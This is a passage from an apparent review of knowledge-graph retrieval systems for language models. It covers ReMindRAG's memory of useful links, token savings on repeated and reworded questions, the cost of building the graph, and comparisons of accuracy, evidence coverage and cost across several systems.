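Over repeated searches on the same question, the length of a link's vector v grows from 0 to 0.64, then to 0.98 and 1.00. Since v changes little after the first few searches, one unusual question can't easily overwrite it. If a link did not help, the program reduces the part of v that points towards the question.

When the next question arrives, the program follows every link from the starting entities for which

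0.1 · (similarity of the two nodes) + 0.9 · (q · v) > 0.55

without calling the language model. Take a link between two nodes with a similarity of 0.5. If the question is the same as before, the score after one search is 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.64 = 0.62, which is enough. If the question is a rewording with a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the score is 0.51, and the program doesn't follow the link. After a second search on the original question, the rewording would score 0.76. The language model takes over only if the facts collected in this way are not enough.

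Hu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on long documents and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average number of tokens the search used per question, after the system had gone through the original questions up to three times.

| Earlier passes | Long documents, same questions | Long documents, reworded | HotpotQA, same questions | HotpotQA, different questions |
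|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,910 | – | 10,160 | – |
| One | 9,680 | 13,980 | 7,730 | 10,570 |
| Two | 7,550 | 9,850 | 6,560 | 9,500 |
| Three | 6,710 | 7,020 | 5,890 | 9,760 |

Savings on reworded questions were small after one pass but about 50% after three, as expected from the formula. The paper reports an average saving of 58.8%, but the largest in this table is 55%.

The memory saved almost nothing on questions that were worded like the originals but had different answers. For example, one original question was whether the film director Scott Derrickson had the same nationality as Ed Wood, and its counterpart was whether Derrickson was born in the same country as the actor Conrad Brooks. The system already had the facts about Derrickson but had to search again for Brooks. This kind of memory is therefore more useful for a help desk that gets the same questions every day than for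 a researcher who rarely repeats one.

Accuracy on repeated HotpotQA questions rose along with the savings, from 74.2% to 87.6%, although nobody told the system which of its answers were right. A second search starts with the useful links from the first and without many of the irrelevant ones, so it can find facts that the first search missed.

### Paying for the graph

Users of Freebase or Wikidata get a graph that other people have already built, while a system that builds one from documents uses tokens to do so before it can answer the first question. In Hu and colleagues' test, ReMindRAG used 2.64 tokens for every token of source text, or 1.25 million in total. On the same documents, HippoRAG2 used 1.87 million tokens and GraphRAG, which also writes summaries of groups of related entities, used 7.31 million.

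How much this matters depends on the number of questions. If preparation costs P, each question costs Q and there are n questions, then

average cost per question = P/n + Q

For ReMindRAG on long documents without any memory, building the graph takes 1.25 million tokens (P) and answering each question takes 14,910 (Q). Over 100 questions, the average is 27,410 tokens per question, nearly half of it from building the graph. Over 10,000 questions, the graph adds only 125 tokens to each. A table that lists only Q would be adequate for the larger workload, but it would badly understate the average for someone with a hundred questions about a single archive.

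### Accuracy, evidence and cost in the same test

A system can also save money by searching less and answering from memory. Plan-on-Graph, for example, answered "Kenya Airways" after retrieving one of the four supporting triples and skipped the searches for the other three. This would look like efficiency in a table of accuracy and cost, so a fair comparison also needs to include evidence coverage.

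The main studies each measure only two of accuracy, cost and coverage. Terrenzi and Ayvaz measured accuracy and cost. Their agent has to cite facts that contain its answer, but not the whole chain of facts from the topic entity, and their test sets don't list the supporting triples needed to check that chain. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and coverage on GTSQA, which does list them, but their main comparison leaves out Search-on-Graph and the delegating agent. It is therefore unknown whether the delegating agent, which costs half as much as Search-on-Graph, retrieves as much of the evidence.

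Studies of retrieval from documents show how such a test could be run. *Scan or Index?* (2026) measures answer quality, evidence coverage, response time and the price of model calls on the same questions, and spreads the cost of preparation over repeated use. *RLM-on-KG* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a graph that links passages mentioning the same entities. Its agent used about 50,000 tokens per question and took two to five minutes to retrieve evidence, while a simpler method that made no model calls during retrieval used about 2,000 tokens and took less than a second. About 35,000 of the agent's tokens were search results that the model had to read. Terrenzi and Ayvaz give this kind of reading to a cheaper model.

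The kinds of errors a system makes also matter when comparing costs. *Beyond Similarity Search* tested three systems on questions about companies, with 60 attempts each. One searched a graph, one wrote SQL queries, and one searched text by similarity. They used 520,929, 144,068 and 118,185 tokens respectively. The graph system had the highest cost per successful attempt, but it never gave an answer without citing a source. The SQL system gave 10 answers without a source and made 6 false statements. The text system declined to answer 39 times and stated nothing false. For a company that has to check every answer, the graph system's extra tokens could cost less than the staff time spent looking for missing sources. But on one type of question, the graph system used 12 times as many tokens as the SQL system and succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts, while the SQL system succeeded in all 15.
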